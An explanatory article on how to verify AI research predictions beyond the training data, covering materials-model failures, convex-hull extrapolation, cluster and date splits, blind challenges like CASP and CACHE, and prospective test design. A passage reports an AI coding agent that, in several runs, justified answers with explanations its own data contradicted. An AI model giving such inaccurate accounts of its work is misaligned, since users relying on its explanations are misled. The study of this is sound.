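# How to verify AI research results that go beyond the data the AI was trained and tested on

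## Why useful research results fall outside an AI's track record

AI systems now predict the properties of materials and drugs, write mathematical proofs, and in some laboratories plan and run whole experiments. Verifying one of their results means finding good grounds for relying on it. This is easy when somebody already knows the right answer and can compare the result with it. But people mostly want these systems for answers that nobody has, so they must decide whether to act on a result without a known answer to check it against.

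The formation energy of a compound is the energy gained or lost when it forms from its elements, and it helps chemists judge whether the compound could exist. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained several models to predict it. They held back a random fifth of a database of 146,000 materials for testing and trained the models on the rest. The best model, a neural network called ALIGNN, was off by 0.033 electronvolts per atom on average. They also retrained it with every compound of one chosen element left out, then tested it on those compounds. When the missing element was hydrogen or fluorine, the model did worse than guessing the average energy of the test compounds every time. The test on the random fifth did not reveal this weakness, so the small error there is not enough reason by itself for a chemist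 to spend two months trying to make a new compound that the model proposes.

### The argument from track records

The worry behind this case is an argument with three premises:

1. Trust in an AI's result rests on the AI's track record, meaning its performance on cases with known answers.
2. A track record supports trust only in cases similar to the ones it covers.
3. The most valuable research results concern cases that are not similar to those.

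So trust is weakest where value is greatest.

Versions of all three premises appear in the literature. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) links trust in predictions without known answers to a model's performance on unseen data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs added assumptions. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, describes novel inputs as the usual situation in materials science and drug discovery.

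Each premise has exceptions that matter in practice. But the argument also depends a good deal on the word "similar", which has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### What "similar" can mean

A distribution is a population of cases together with how often each kind of case occurs. Each case has inputs X, such as a description of a compound, and an answer Y, such as the compound's formation energy. A new case is in distribution if it comes from the same population as the cases the system was trained and tested on, and out of distribution if it does not.

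The population can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer, written P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Under concept shift, the relation changes, so the same input now has a different answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation. To cope with it, a system needs new examples with known answers.

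On paper the two shifts are quite distinct. Far from the data they are not, as Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, explain. Older theory bounds a model's error on new cases by adding up its error on old cases, the distance between the old and new inputs, and a term for concept shift. That last term can be the average, over the new inputs, of

|f_old(x) − f_new(x)|,

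where f_old and f_new are the old and new relations between input and answer. But suppose some new inputs lie where the old population had no cases at all. The old data then leave f_old(x) completely open at those points. One can fill in any value without contradicting a single observation, and the bound becomes worthless. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing new inputs with nearby old ones and comparing the answers within each pair. This makes the shift measurable again, but the measurement needs known answers for the new cases, and for a compound that nobody has made there are none.

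The laws of physics do not change when hydrogen enters a compound, so the models' failure on hydrogen compounds is covariate shift if the compounds are described completely. But Li and colleagues traced the failure mainly to chemistry: the link between composition and energy that the models had learned from other elements did not carry over to hydrogen. The old data alone could not have shown which description was right.

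Interpolation is prediction between known examples, and extrapolation is prediction outside the region they cover. A result is novel if nobody knew it before, wherever it lies relative to an AI's training data. A new compound, for example, may lie between two familiar ones. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) describes a more radical possibility, in which all known examples lie on a line or plane within a larger space and the new case lies off it. Ord's example is the curve cos(√(x² + 400)). Someone who notices that it is a slice through a circular ripple on a pond, cos(r), can predict the water's height everywhere. Ord connects such leaps with creativity that changes the dimensions of a problem. But infinitely many surfaces pass through any such curve, and the guess is good only because one of them is much simpler than the rest.

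### The convex hull, and why it settles little

One common definition of "the region covered by known examples" is their convex hull. With one input, the hull is the range from the lowest known value to the highest. If a metallurgist has measured alloys with 10, 25 and 60 per cent nickel, the hull runs from 10 to 60 per cent, so predicting the hardness of an alloy with 40 per cent nickel is interpolation, and predicting it at 80 per cent is extrapolation. With two inputs, such as nickel content and furnace temperature, each measured alloy is like a pin on a board, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In general, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the known points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

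With only two inputs, a case can fall well outside the known data even when each input is within its known range. Suppose that temperature rises with nickel content among the known alloys. An alloy with little nickel and a high temperature would then be far from all of them. Each additional input multiplies the number of untried combinations.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly falls outside if N is smaller. That threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. This happens because volume in high dimensions is concentrated near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization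 via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius holds about a tenth of the area of a flat disc, but more than 99 per cent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball, so practically every point, including a new one, is an outlier in some direction.

Real data behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues examined images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in the internal representation of a trained network. When they used 10 of its 512 dimensions, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26 per cent with 20 dimensions and 1 per cent with 30. The test images come from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. So this definition counts nearly every new case as extrapolation, including easy ones, and being outside the hull is very weak evidence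 of error. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports the same problem for models of atoms and materials, where a hull test would label most of the space out of distribution.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that most of the dimensions in this count are only apparent. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last layer of some small image classifiers to eight numbers, or even four, the classifiers kept their accuracy, and almost all test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. Despite this difference from the earlier result, the two works agree on the practical question. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so they could be compared directly with those outside. Hull membership turned out to be an unreliable guide to which images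 the network got right, and distance to the nearest training example was a much better one. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and small pictures, so the exact numbers should not be relied on much. Still, it seems more useful to ask how close a new case is to known cases, measured by the features that matter for the answer, than whether it falls inside the hull.

### Discoveries that fill gaps

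The claim that valuable results are dissimilar from known ones looks too strong. Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests that each left a whole category out of the training data, such as an element, a column of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry. Most people would call all of these tests out of distribution, yet when one element was left out, the model ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85 per cent of cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A much simpler model did so in 68 per cent. The models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so the training data usually includes elements whose attributes are close to those of the missing one on several sides.

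Li and colleagues distinguish test cases that merely differ from the training set in some statistic from those that fall outside the region the training data cover in the model's own representation. Compounds of five or more elements had been a prominent example of generalisation, but 92 per cent of them lay inside that region, even for a model trained only on simpler compounds. In another database, 87 per cent of oxygen compounds lay outside the region when the model was trained without oxygen, and its predictions there were close to useless.

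These percentages call for caution because Li and colleagues drew the region on a two-dimensional map of the representation, and such maps distort the data. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight popular mapping methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but all eight methods lost that information. The map in the materials study still separated good predictions from bad ones overall, though not in every case.

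More training data also do not reliably improve an AI's predictions outside the region those data cover. When Li and colleagues enlarged a hydrogen-free training set from ten thousand to a million materials, the model's error on familiar compounds kept falling, which improved its track record, but its error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold.

### Regularities that reach beyond the data

A record can also support conclusions about dissimilar cases, if something connects them. Newton's law of gravitation covers planets that nobody had seen when Newton wrote it down. In statistics, extreme value theory does a more modest version of this job. Engelke and colleagues describe its central result: for most familiar distributions, the values above a high threshold u follow approximately one family of curves,

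P(X ≤ x | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

with one parameter σ for scale and another, γ, for how heavy the tail is. Engineers can fit both to ordinary large floods and then estimate the chance of a flood bigger than any on record. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves something comparable for very smooth functions, where a learned approximation can stay accurate well outside the training region, and how far outside depends on how smooth the function is. In both cases the extra reach comes from an assumption, and the assumption needs its own support.

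A further problem is that the AI may not have learned the regularity in the first place. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated orbit sequences. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on the same scale as before. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of a single mass. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time. Newton's law holds far from the data, but the network's excellent record was no evidence that its predictions would follow the law there.

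Weather forecasting seemed for a while to show clearly that AI fails beyond its data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 160,000 heat records from 2020. Each was hotter than anything at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years the training data came from. The AI models mostly beat the leading physics-based model on average but did worse than it on the records, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang likened this to "an implicit ceiling".

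Later work has largely overturned that reading, at least for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that the AI models in the earlier comparison gave a single forecast that estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the hottest of them. The physics-based forecast simulated one possible course of the weather, so it could reach those extremes. They therefore compared systems that all forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based range, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the AI system with fewer such misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored the older single-forecast models by how much information their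 forecasts carry, and also found AI ahead in most settings, including at record thresholds.

One plausible reason the records turned out to be manageable is that they are local. A temperature can be unprecedented for one place in May and ordinary elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that an AI model predicted the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because the rain resembled past storms in other regions. If so, the AI was filling a gap in its training data.

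### Checks that do not depend on the AI

An AI's result can be trusted without a track record if an independent check confirms it, meaning a check whose reliability does not depend on the AI. If a chemist makes a proposed compound and measures it, the model's past errors have no bearing on whether the compound is real. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a separate program has verified line by line. The AI's track record is then mainly useful for deciding which proposals are worth checking.

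Such checks are much better in some fields than in others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith contrasts mathematics and the experimental sciences, which have established ways to evaluate a claim, with conceptual work such as philosophy and futurism, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it" and have been less successful at reaching agreement. Checks also have track records of their own. The 0.033 electronvolt figure in the opening case measured agreement with calculated energies, so it depends on those calculations being right about real materials.

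### New results from familiar methods

Another flaw in the argument is that a new result often comes from a familiar kind of task. A program that has correctly multiplied a million pairs of numbers can do the same for a pair that nobody has multiplied before, and the task is familiar even though the product is new. For a research assistant, the relevant record is how often its method has worked under similar conditions.

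Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gives some evidence of how much this matters. Eulig had a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light in a simulated particle detector in ice. When the prompt supplied a good measure, the share of light arriving within about a nanosecond of the first photon, the agent computed it correctly in all five runs and noticed where it became unreliable. When the prompt left the choice of measure open, the agent failed in all five runs to find a timing measure that worked across the tested distances. Both conditions used the same simulator and the same model, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the agent was clearly better at carrying out a method than at finding one.

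Trusting a result is also different from trusting the process behind it. Across 28 runs with three models, Eulig counted seven in which the agent reached an answer that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted or that went well beyond what it had tested. For instance, three agents measured the fraction of light that fell in the first part of each event's own time span. At 10 metres from the detector, this fraction separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce the sharper first burst of light, when it is actually muons that do. At 25 metres, both averages were 0.51. Someone with a detector at 10 metres could rerun the numbers and rely on the separation, but someone planning one at 25 metres would need the explanation to be right.

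A sound process can also fail. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrived per event, and even the good measure could not reliably separate the particles in runs of fifty events. The remedy was to use more events.

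## Held-out, blind and prospective tests

The formation-energy model that failed on hydrogen compounds had done very well on a held-out test, which uses cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. Those cases were a random fifth of the database, and many had close relatives in the other four fifths. How much a test proves depends largely on how the tester chooses the cases, and choosing at random proves the least. Holding out whole families of cases, or everything that appeared after a certain date, makes a stronger test. Blind challenges are stronger still, because an outside organiser controls the answers. The best evidence usually comes from a prospective test, in which predictions about the candidates people want to use are final before anyone has measured the answers.

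### Random splits and the lookup table

The standard way to hold out cases at random is k-fold cross-validation. A tester shuffles the known cases into k parts of about equal size, trains the model on all parts but one, measures its errors on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. Models often score very well on such tests. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, list published examples from materials science, including a model of the fatigue strength of steel that scored 0.98 out of 1, but they doubt that these scores mean much for discovery.

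They contrast the problem with predicting which films a Netflix customer will like. Nearly every customer resembles some others, and a wrong prediction for an unusual customer matters little to the company, whereas a materials scientist is looking for unusual materials. Materials databases also tend to contain many slight variants of a few parent compounds. If one variant is in the training set, it works as a lookup table for all the other variants of the same parent.

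Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, are a good example. This temperature is unusually high in the copper-based family called cuprates, which includes yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO). When Meredig and colleagues held out YBCO in a random split, the model still predicted a high critical temperature for it. But the model had trained on many other cuprates, so this did not show that it could discover a cuprate without having seen others. When they removed the other cuprates from the training data too, the model predicted that YBCO would be a below-average superconductor.

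### Holding out whole clusters

Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation as a harder test. The tester puts all input variables on a common scale, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the cases into k clusters, assigning each case to the cluster with the nearest centre. For each cluster in turn, the tester trains the model on all the other clusters and uses it to predict the cases in the one left out. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters, the tester repeats the clustering and testing for every k from 2 to 10 and reports the median score and its spread.

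They also added a naive baseline that copies the answer of the nearest known case. It cannot extrapolate, so a model that does no better has shown no skill beyond lookup. They compared this baseline with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and with ridge regression, which fits a linear relation. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. In each cell, the first number comes from random splits and the second from cluster splits.

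| Data | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.87 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.30 |
| Performance of thermoelectric materials | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.10 |
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 / 0.24 | 0.96 / 0.05 | 0.98 / −0.41 |

The steel models went from nearly perfect to nearly useless, and ridge regression tended to rank the steels in the wrong order. For superconductors, the random forest barely beat copying the nearest neighbour on random splits and did clearly worse than copying on cluster splits. Without this nearest-neighbour baseline, a reader might take the score of 0.87 as evidence of real understanding.

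A weakness of the cluster test is that its result depends on how the data are clustered. Meredig and colleagues tested a random forest on artificial data with three tight groups. The median correlation over all values of k, the number of clusters, was 0.97, but the standard deviation was 0.81 because performance collapsed when k matched the real number of groups. With more clusters than groups, some cases from the same group as each held-out case stayed in the training set, so the median was high even though the model failed when a whole group was held out.

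A model with a low score can still be useful. The same work cites simulations in which a model chose experiments one at a time, always selecting the material whose predicted critical temperature was most uncertain. It reached the cuprates in fewer experiments than an unguided search, although it could not have predicted them at the start. Meredig and colleagues conclude that such models are better for deciding what to measure next than for picking the best materials from a list in one go.

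### Holding out elements, crystal types and scaffolds

A tester who knows some chemistry can choose the families by hand. Li and colleagues showed that this is often no stricter than leaving the choice to an algorithm. Most of their 700 tests were interpolation, because the training set still covered the region around the test cases.

Holding out crystals by symmetry is the clearest case of a test set that still resembles the training data. When Li and colleagues held out all crystals of one symmetry type (a space group), the best model scored above 0.95 every time, and above 0.98 in 88 per cent of the tests. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so a database without any cubic crystals still contains near-copies of them. Li and colleagues then tried to exclude such near-copies by grouping crystals by overall structural similarity. The best model still scored above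 0.95 for every group but one, where it scored 0.86.

Chemical families gave more mixed results. When a whole row of the periodic table was left out of training, the same model scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the fourth, fifth and sixth rows, where it could learn from the rows above and below. It did worst on the first row, which contains hydrogen, and the second, which contains oxygen and fluorine. A model that reads text descriptions of crystals did worse than the others in most of the tests that left out one element, although it scored well on random splits. This is probably because it treats each element's name as an unrelated word, while the other models receive the elements' attributes. Whether a split tests extrapolation can therefore depend on the model.

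The average score for a family of compounds can also mislead. In one database, 24 per cent of the magnesium compounds lay outside the region that the magnesium-free training data covered, and the predictions for these were much worse than for the rest. When the training data contained no oxygen compounds, predictions for the few oxygen compounds inside the region it covered scored above 0.9, although predictions for the family as a whole failed. A chemist interested in one compound therefore needs to know whether it lies inside the region that the training data covered.

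More training data helped where the test was easy. With compounds of five or more elements held out, the model's error fell steadily as the training set grew, and was even lower than its error on a random sample. On the harder fluorine test, going from a hundred to a hundred thousand fluorine-free materials only made the predictions worse. With longer training, one model's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose for the rest, while its error on familiar materials kept falling. Developers who decide when to stop training by watching a random held-out set may therefore stop at the wrong point for new chemistry. In the hydrogen test, a model trained on 1 per cent of the data made errors in both directions, while the model trained on all of it consistently predicted energies that were too high. Li and colleagues did not find the root cause of these effects.

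Predictions with consistent errors can still be useful for ranking. The predicted energies had a correlation of 0.7 with the true energies for the hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for the oxygen compounds. A chemist could not use the predictions to decide whether a compound is stable, but could use them to decide which of fifty compounds to examine first. A test should therefore measure the accuracy of whatever the user will rely on, such as the energy values or the ranking.

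Drug researchers often split their data by molecular scaffold, the core of connected rings left after removing a molecule's side groups. Molecules with the same scaffold all go into either the training set or the test set. This prevents the crudest lookups, but swapping a single ring atom creates a new scaffold while barely changing the molecule, so nearly identical molecules can still end up on both sides of the split. Splits by crystal symmetry have the same weakness. Some benchmarks, such as Matbench Discovery for crystal stability, take their test cases from a different collection than their training data.

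Researchers can also hold out extreme values. In *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sort the cases by one variable, train on the first 80 per cent and test on the last 20 per cent, then repeat this in the opposite direction and for every other variable. To show why this is needed, they trained eleven standard methods on the simple relation y = x, with x from 400 to 1,000, and tested them on values up to 1,400. The methods built from decision trees were almost perfect inside the training range, so a random split of that range would not have revealed that their predictions were flat above it. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and outputs a typical value for each group, so every input above 1,000 gets the value of the top group.

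A random forest was the best or second-best model in Li and colleagues' hardest tests, even though it cannot predict beyond the range of values in its training data. Perhaps that restriction limited the size of its errors. It still performed poorly, as did the other models.

### Splitting by date, and leakage

In a date split, the model trains on what was known before a certain date and has to predict what people found later. Yu and colleagues consider this the closest a test on old data can come to a prospective test, because the test cases differ from the training cases in the way that new discoveries differ from earlier ones. They cite a case where the accuracy of models trained on the 2018 version of a large materials database dropped severely on compounds added by 2021. But many datasets have no dates, and later work often consists of variations on earlier work, so near-duplicates can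 appear on both sides of the split.

Near-duplicates are one form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Exact copies are easy to remove, but removing near-duplicates requires deciding how similar training and test examples can be, which depends on the features that matter for the answer.

Leakage is harder to rule out for language models because their training text is a large share of everything written before the knowledge cutoff, the date at which that text ends. If a tester asks a model to predict the outcome of an experiment published before that date, the model may answer correctly by recalling the result. Searching the training text for the test question cannot rule this out, since a review article or news report may describe the result in different words. Outside testers usually cannot search the training text at all.

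Tests that replay finished research to see whether an AI reaches the published conclusion can leak information about the answer, even if they use only results published after the model's training cutoff. A result may be public before a journal publishes it. If a model's training text ends in January 2026 and a journal publishes an experiment in March, the model may still have learned from a draft that the researchers posted online the previous October. Developers also train models further on newer material, and an agent with web access can look the answer up. Even without these problems, the choice of question can provide a hint, because people tend to write test questions about experiments that worked.

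### Blind challenges

A test's answers cannot leak if they do not exist yet. The best-known challenge that works this way is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction, in which participants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. CASP (2026) describes its seventeenth round. From May to August 2026, the organisers looked for proteins whose structures laboratories were about to determine and released their sequences. More than 100 research centres sent in tens of thousands of predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones as these become available. CASP counted 269 registered groups, including 74 servers that work without human help. Predictions closed on 11 September, and the organisers scheduled the assessment for release just before their conference on 30 November.

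In the sixteenth round of CASP, groups predicted the structures of single proteins much more reliably than those of protein complexes. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predicting the fold of a single protein domain is nearly a solved problem, and that at least one group got each fold right. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that predicting how several proteins fit together is still unsolved. More than 30 per cent of the targets in that category were very hard, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and each group got only about a quarter of the hard ones right. Most groups used versions of the same program, AlphaFold, as their core tool. These tests exist to prevent mistakes such as trusting AlphaFold on antibodies because of its record on single proteins.

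CASP can do this because it scores the two tasks separately. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) notes that complexes have had their own category since 2014 and that a sister organisation provides a second, independent view of the results. However, every target is a protein whose structure some laboratory manages to determine. Proteins for which all experimental methods fail never become targets, although predictions would be most useful for those.

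CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, runs a similar challenge for drug discovery. Teams look for small molecules that bind to a given protein, and the organisers buy and test the molecules. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) calls this a rigorous test because it relies on new experiments and tends to use targets with few known binders. *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV‑2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot* describes one team's entry, and participants have an interest in praising the challenge, but the paper reasonably argues that blind testing, despite its high cost, produces data without the biases of retrospective studies.

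The most recent results concern MCHR1, a receptor involved in obesity and sleep. CACHE reports that 24 teams each nominated up to 100 purchasable compounds, and the laboratory tested 1,455 of them. At a fixed concentration, 147 blocked at least half of the binding of a known drug-like molecule, and 44 still looked promising when the laboratory varied the dose. Each team with a promising compound could then choose up to 50 close relatives in total for testing, because similar molecules should share a real effect but not an experimental accident. Only 16 of the original compounds had relatives that bound reasonably well. The hit rate, the share of tested candidates that turn out to have the predicted property, was therefore 10, 3 or 1 per cent, depending on which of the three tests a compound must pass to count as a hit.

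A committee of outside experts scored the compounds without knowing which team had proposed them, and judged that nine teams had convincingly found binders. The numbers are too small to rank the methods. The 16 confirmed compounds came from 12 teams. If 16 successes were spread at random among 24 equally good teams, about 12 teams would get at least one, so this count gives no reason to think that any team was better than another. The potency and novelty scores add some information, but five of the nine successful teams got their whole score from one compound. In a side task, all teams could also pick likely binders from the combined list of 1,455 compounds. Three teams whose own compounds had scored zero did well at this, and one of the nine successful teams scored zero.

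*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round that bears more directly on results outside the known data. Teams searched for molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein, and the organisers explicitly asked for new chemical scaffolds. Over 85 per cent of the 1,739 compounds tested were chemically novel. But like the best binders already known, 27 of the 28 compounds that did well enough to enter the second stage contained a ring system that imitates adenine, part of the protein's natural partner. The teams could not confirm the one exception because the follow-up compounds they had chosen were not closely related to it.

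The methods proposed many new scaffolds, but almost all the molecules that worked had familiar ones. Herasymenko and colleagues offer two explanations. Other scaffolds that fit this pocket may be rare, since evolution shaped it to hold adenine, or the catalogue may contain some that the methods could not recognise. X-ray images of the protein did show a few different molecules in the pocket, all binding weakly. The test cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case an overall hit rate would have been a very poor guide to the hit rate for new scaffolds.

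Blind challenges are also slow. Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026) announced the results of the MCHR1 round in August 2026 and gives its launch date as December 2023. The organisers' remark that "no single breakthrough has yet emerged" therefore applies to methods that are a few years old, a long time in AI.

### Does predicting a fact count for more than fitting it?

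All this effort assumes that a correct prediction is better evidence than a good fit to known facts. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They say that a theory predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to, and accommodates data if it was designed to fit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes merely impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later gave the best-known form of the objection, arguing that the order cannot matter in itself because the theory and the data are the same whichever came first. He thought predictions look impressive because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other good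 reason for it.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 prove correct. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about toss 100. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so it is far more likely that this person has some reliable method, even if that seemed improbable beforehand. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, because anyone can then see the pattern.

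Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain when it does matter. Real data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise as well as the underlying pattern. This is overfitting, and it makes later predictions worse. They build on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model M will predict new data:

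score(M) = log Pr(data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the version of M that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth having only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds a theory on all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, or if an onlooker can calculate both theories' scores, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions. But if the onlooker does not know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the onlooker has no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that Annie's method, accommodation, is bad only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

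Users of AI systems are mostly in the position of this onlooker. A large neural network has billions of adjustable parameters, so subtracting k is not much use, and companies rarely publish their training data. Even someone who agrees with Keynes in principle therefore has a practical reason to want predictions made in advance.

Accommodation also has an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that if data existed before anyone thought of a theory, nobody can have manipulated them to support it. When the prediction comes first, a scientist who wants it to succeed has a motive to manipulate the data. Dellsén does not think that this cancels the advantages of prediction, and an experimenter can largely remove the problem by assigning the measurements to people who do not know the prediction.

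When predictions are fixed in advance, the model cannot have fitted the answers, and nobody can adjust the claim to suit them. Fixing predictions also prevents a search through many possible findings for the ones that happened to come out well. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of how parents trained their infants with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. With a hundred such comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five would look significant by chance alone. This matters more now that an AI agent can run thousands of analyses overnight. But a prediction made in advance can still succeed because it was easy or because a faulty instrument confirmed it.

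### What a sound prospective test needs

Before the experiment starts, the testers should deposit the predictions and the exact version of the model where nobody can change them. The deposit should also define success. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* describes one group that counted a molecule as a hit if it worked at 300 micromolar in its first campaign, 200 in its second and 150 in its third. Other researchers might require 1 micromolar. Any of these limits can be reasonable, but testers who choose the limit after the experiment can produce almost any hit rate.

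The testers should also record who made the final selection, because if experts remove the AI's worst suggestions, the test measures the AI and the experts together. In the coronavirus round of CACHE, seven of the nine top teams had planned to check the computer's choices by eye before submitting them, compared with ten of all 23 teams, though these numbers are small.

A hit rate means little on its own, because some problems are easy. The test therefore needs a second set of candidates chosen by the older method. *MoLRSI* (2026), which presents an AI agent that looks for new antibiotics, compares 107 compounds chosen by the agent with 241 chosen by experts. In both sets, a compound counted as a hit if it stopped the growth of a common bacterium at or below the same concentration. But the two sets came from different studies, which may have used different laboratory procedures, so any gap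 between the hit rates could be due to the laboratories. The paper also reports no statistical test of the difference. A better design would let the AI and the experts choose the same number of compounds from the same catalogue and have one laboratory test them all together.

The arms also have to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the AI finds 10 hits among 100 compounds and the experts find 5 among 100. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one test in five.

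CACHE gives an indirect comparison of this sort, since its teams use different methods on the same target. In the coronavirus round, 17 of the 23 teams used machine learning somewhere in their selection, but only three of them were among the seven that the organisers singled out as most successful. The other four used physical simulation alone. This shows that an impressive hit from an AI method doesn't by itself prove that the AI made the difference, though the methods date from about 2022 and today's systems may perform differently.

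The people who measure the samples should not know which arm each one came from. Many readings are ambiguous, and an experimenter who hopes the AI will succeed could easily repeat more of them for the AI's compounds than for the others. Of the 302 coronavirus compounds that went on to a second measurement, some did so because their signal was unclear, for instance because the compound itself interfered with the fluorescence. Using more than one kind of measurement also helps. In that round, X-ray images showed 44 compounds attached to the protein, and half of them had not shown clear binding in the earlier tests.

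Finally, the report should cover every candidate, including those that failed and those that nobody managed to make. In the published results for MCHR1, nine teams have a score of zero. If each team had been left to publish its own results, most of those nine would probably not have done so, and the methods would appear to work nearly always. Protein-binder campaigns have the same problem, because a company may announce its best design without saying how many it tested.

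### The rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. This does not mean that the failure rate is zero, and there is a simple way to work out how high it could still be. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

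(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 300 trials about 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The shortcut, 3/n for n trials, gives slightly high figures when n is very small. For 10 trials it gives 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26 per cent.

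The rule applies to any event that did not happen, including a success. If a CACHE team had 60 compounds tested and none of them bound, its method could still have a true hit rate of 5 per cent. That is more than four times the average rate of confirmed binders in the MCHR1 round, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a method is bad.

The trials must be independent, so near-duplicates don't count as separate trials. Suppose a model correctly predicts 300 compounds, all variants of three parent materials. If the predictions for each parent's variants are either all right or all wrong, n is effectively 3, and the exact upper bound on the error rate is 63 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

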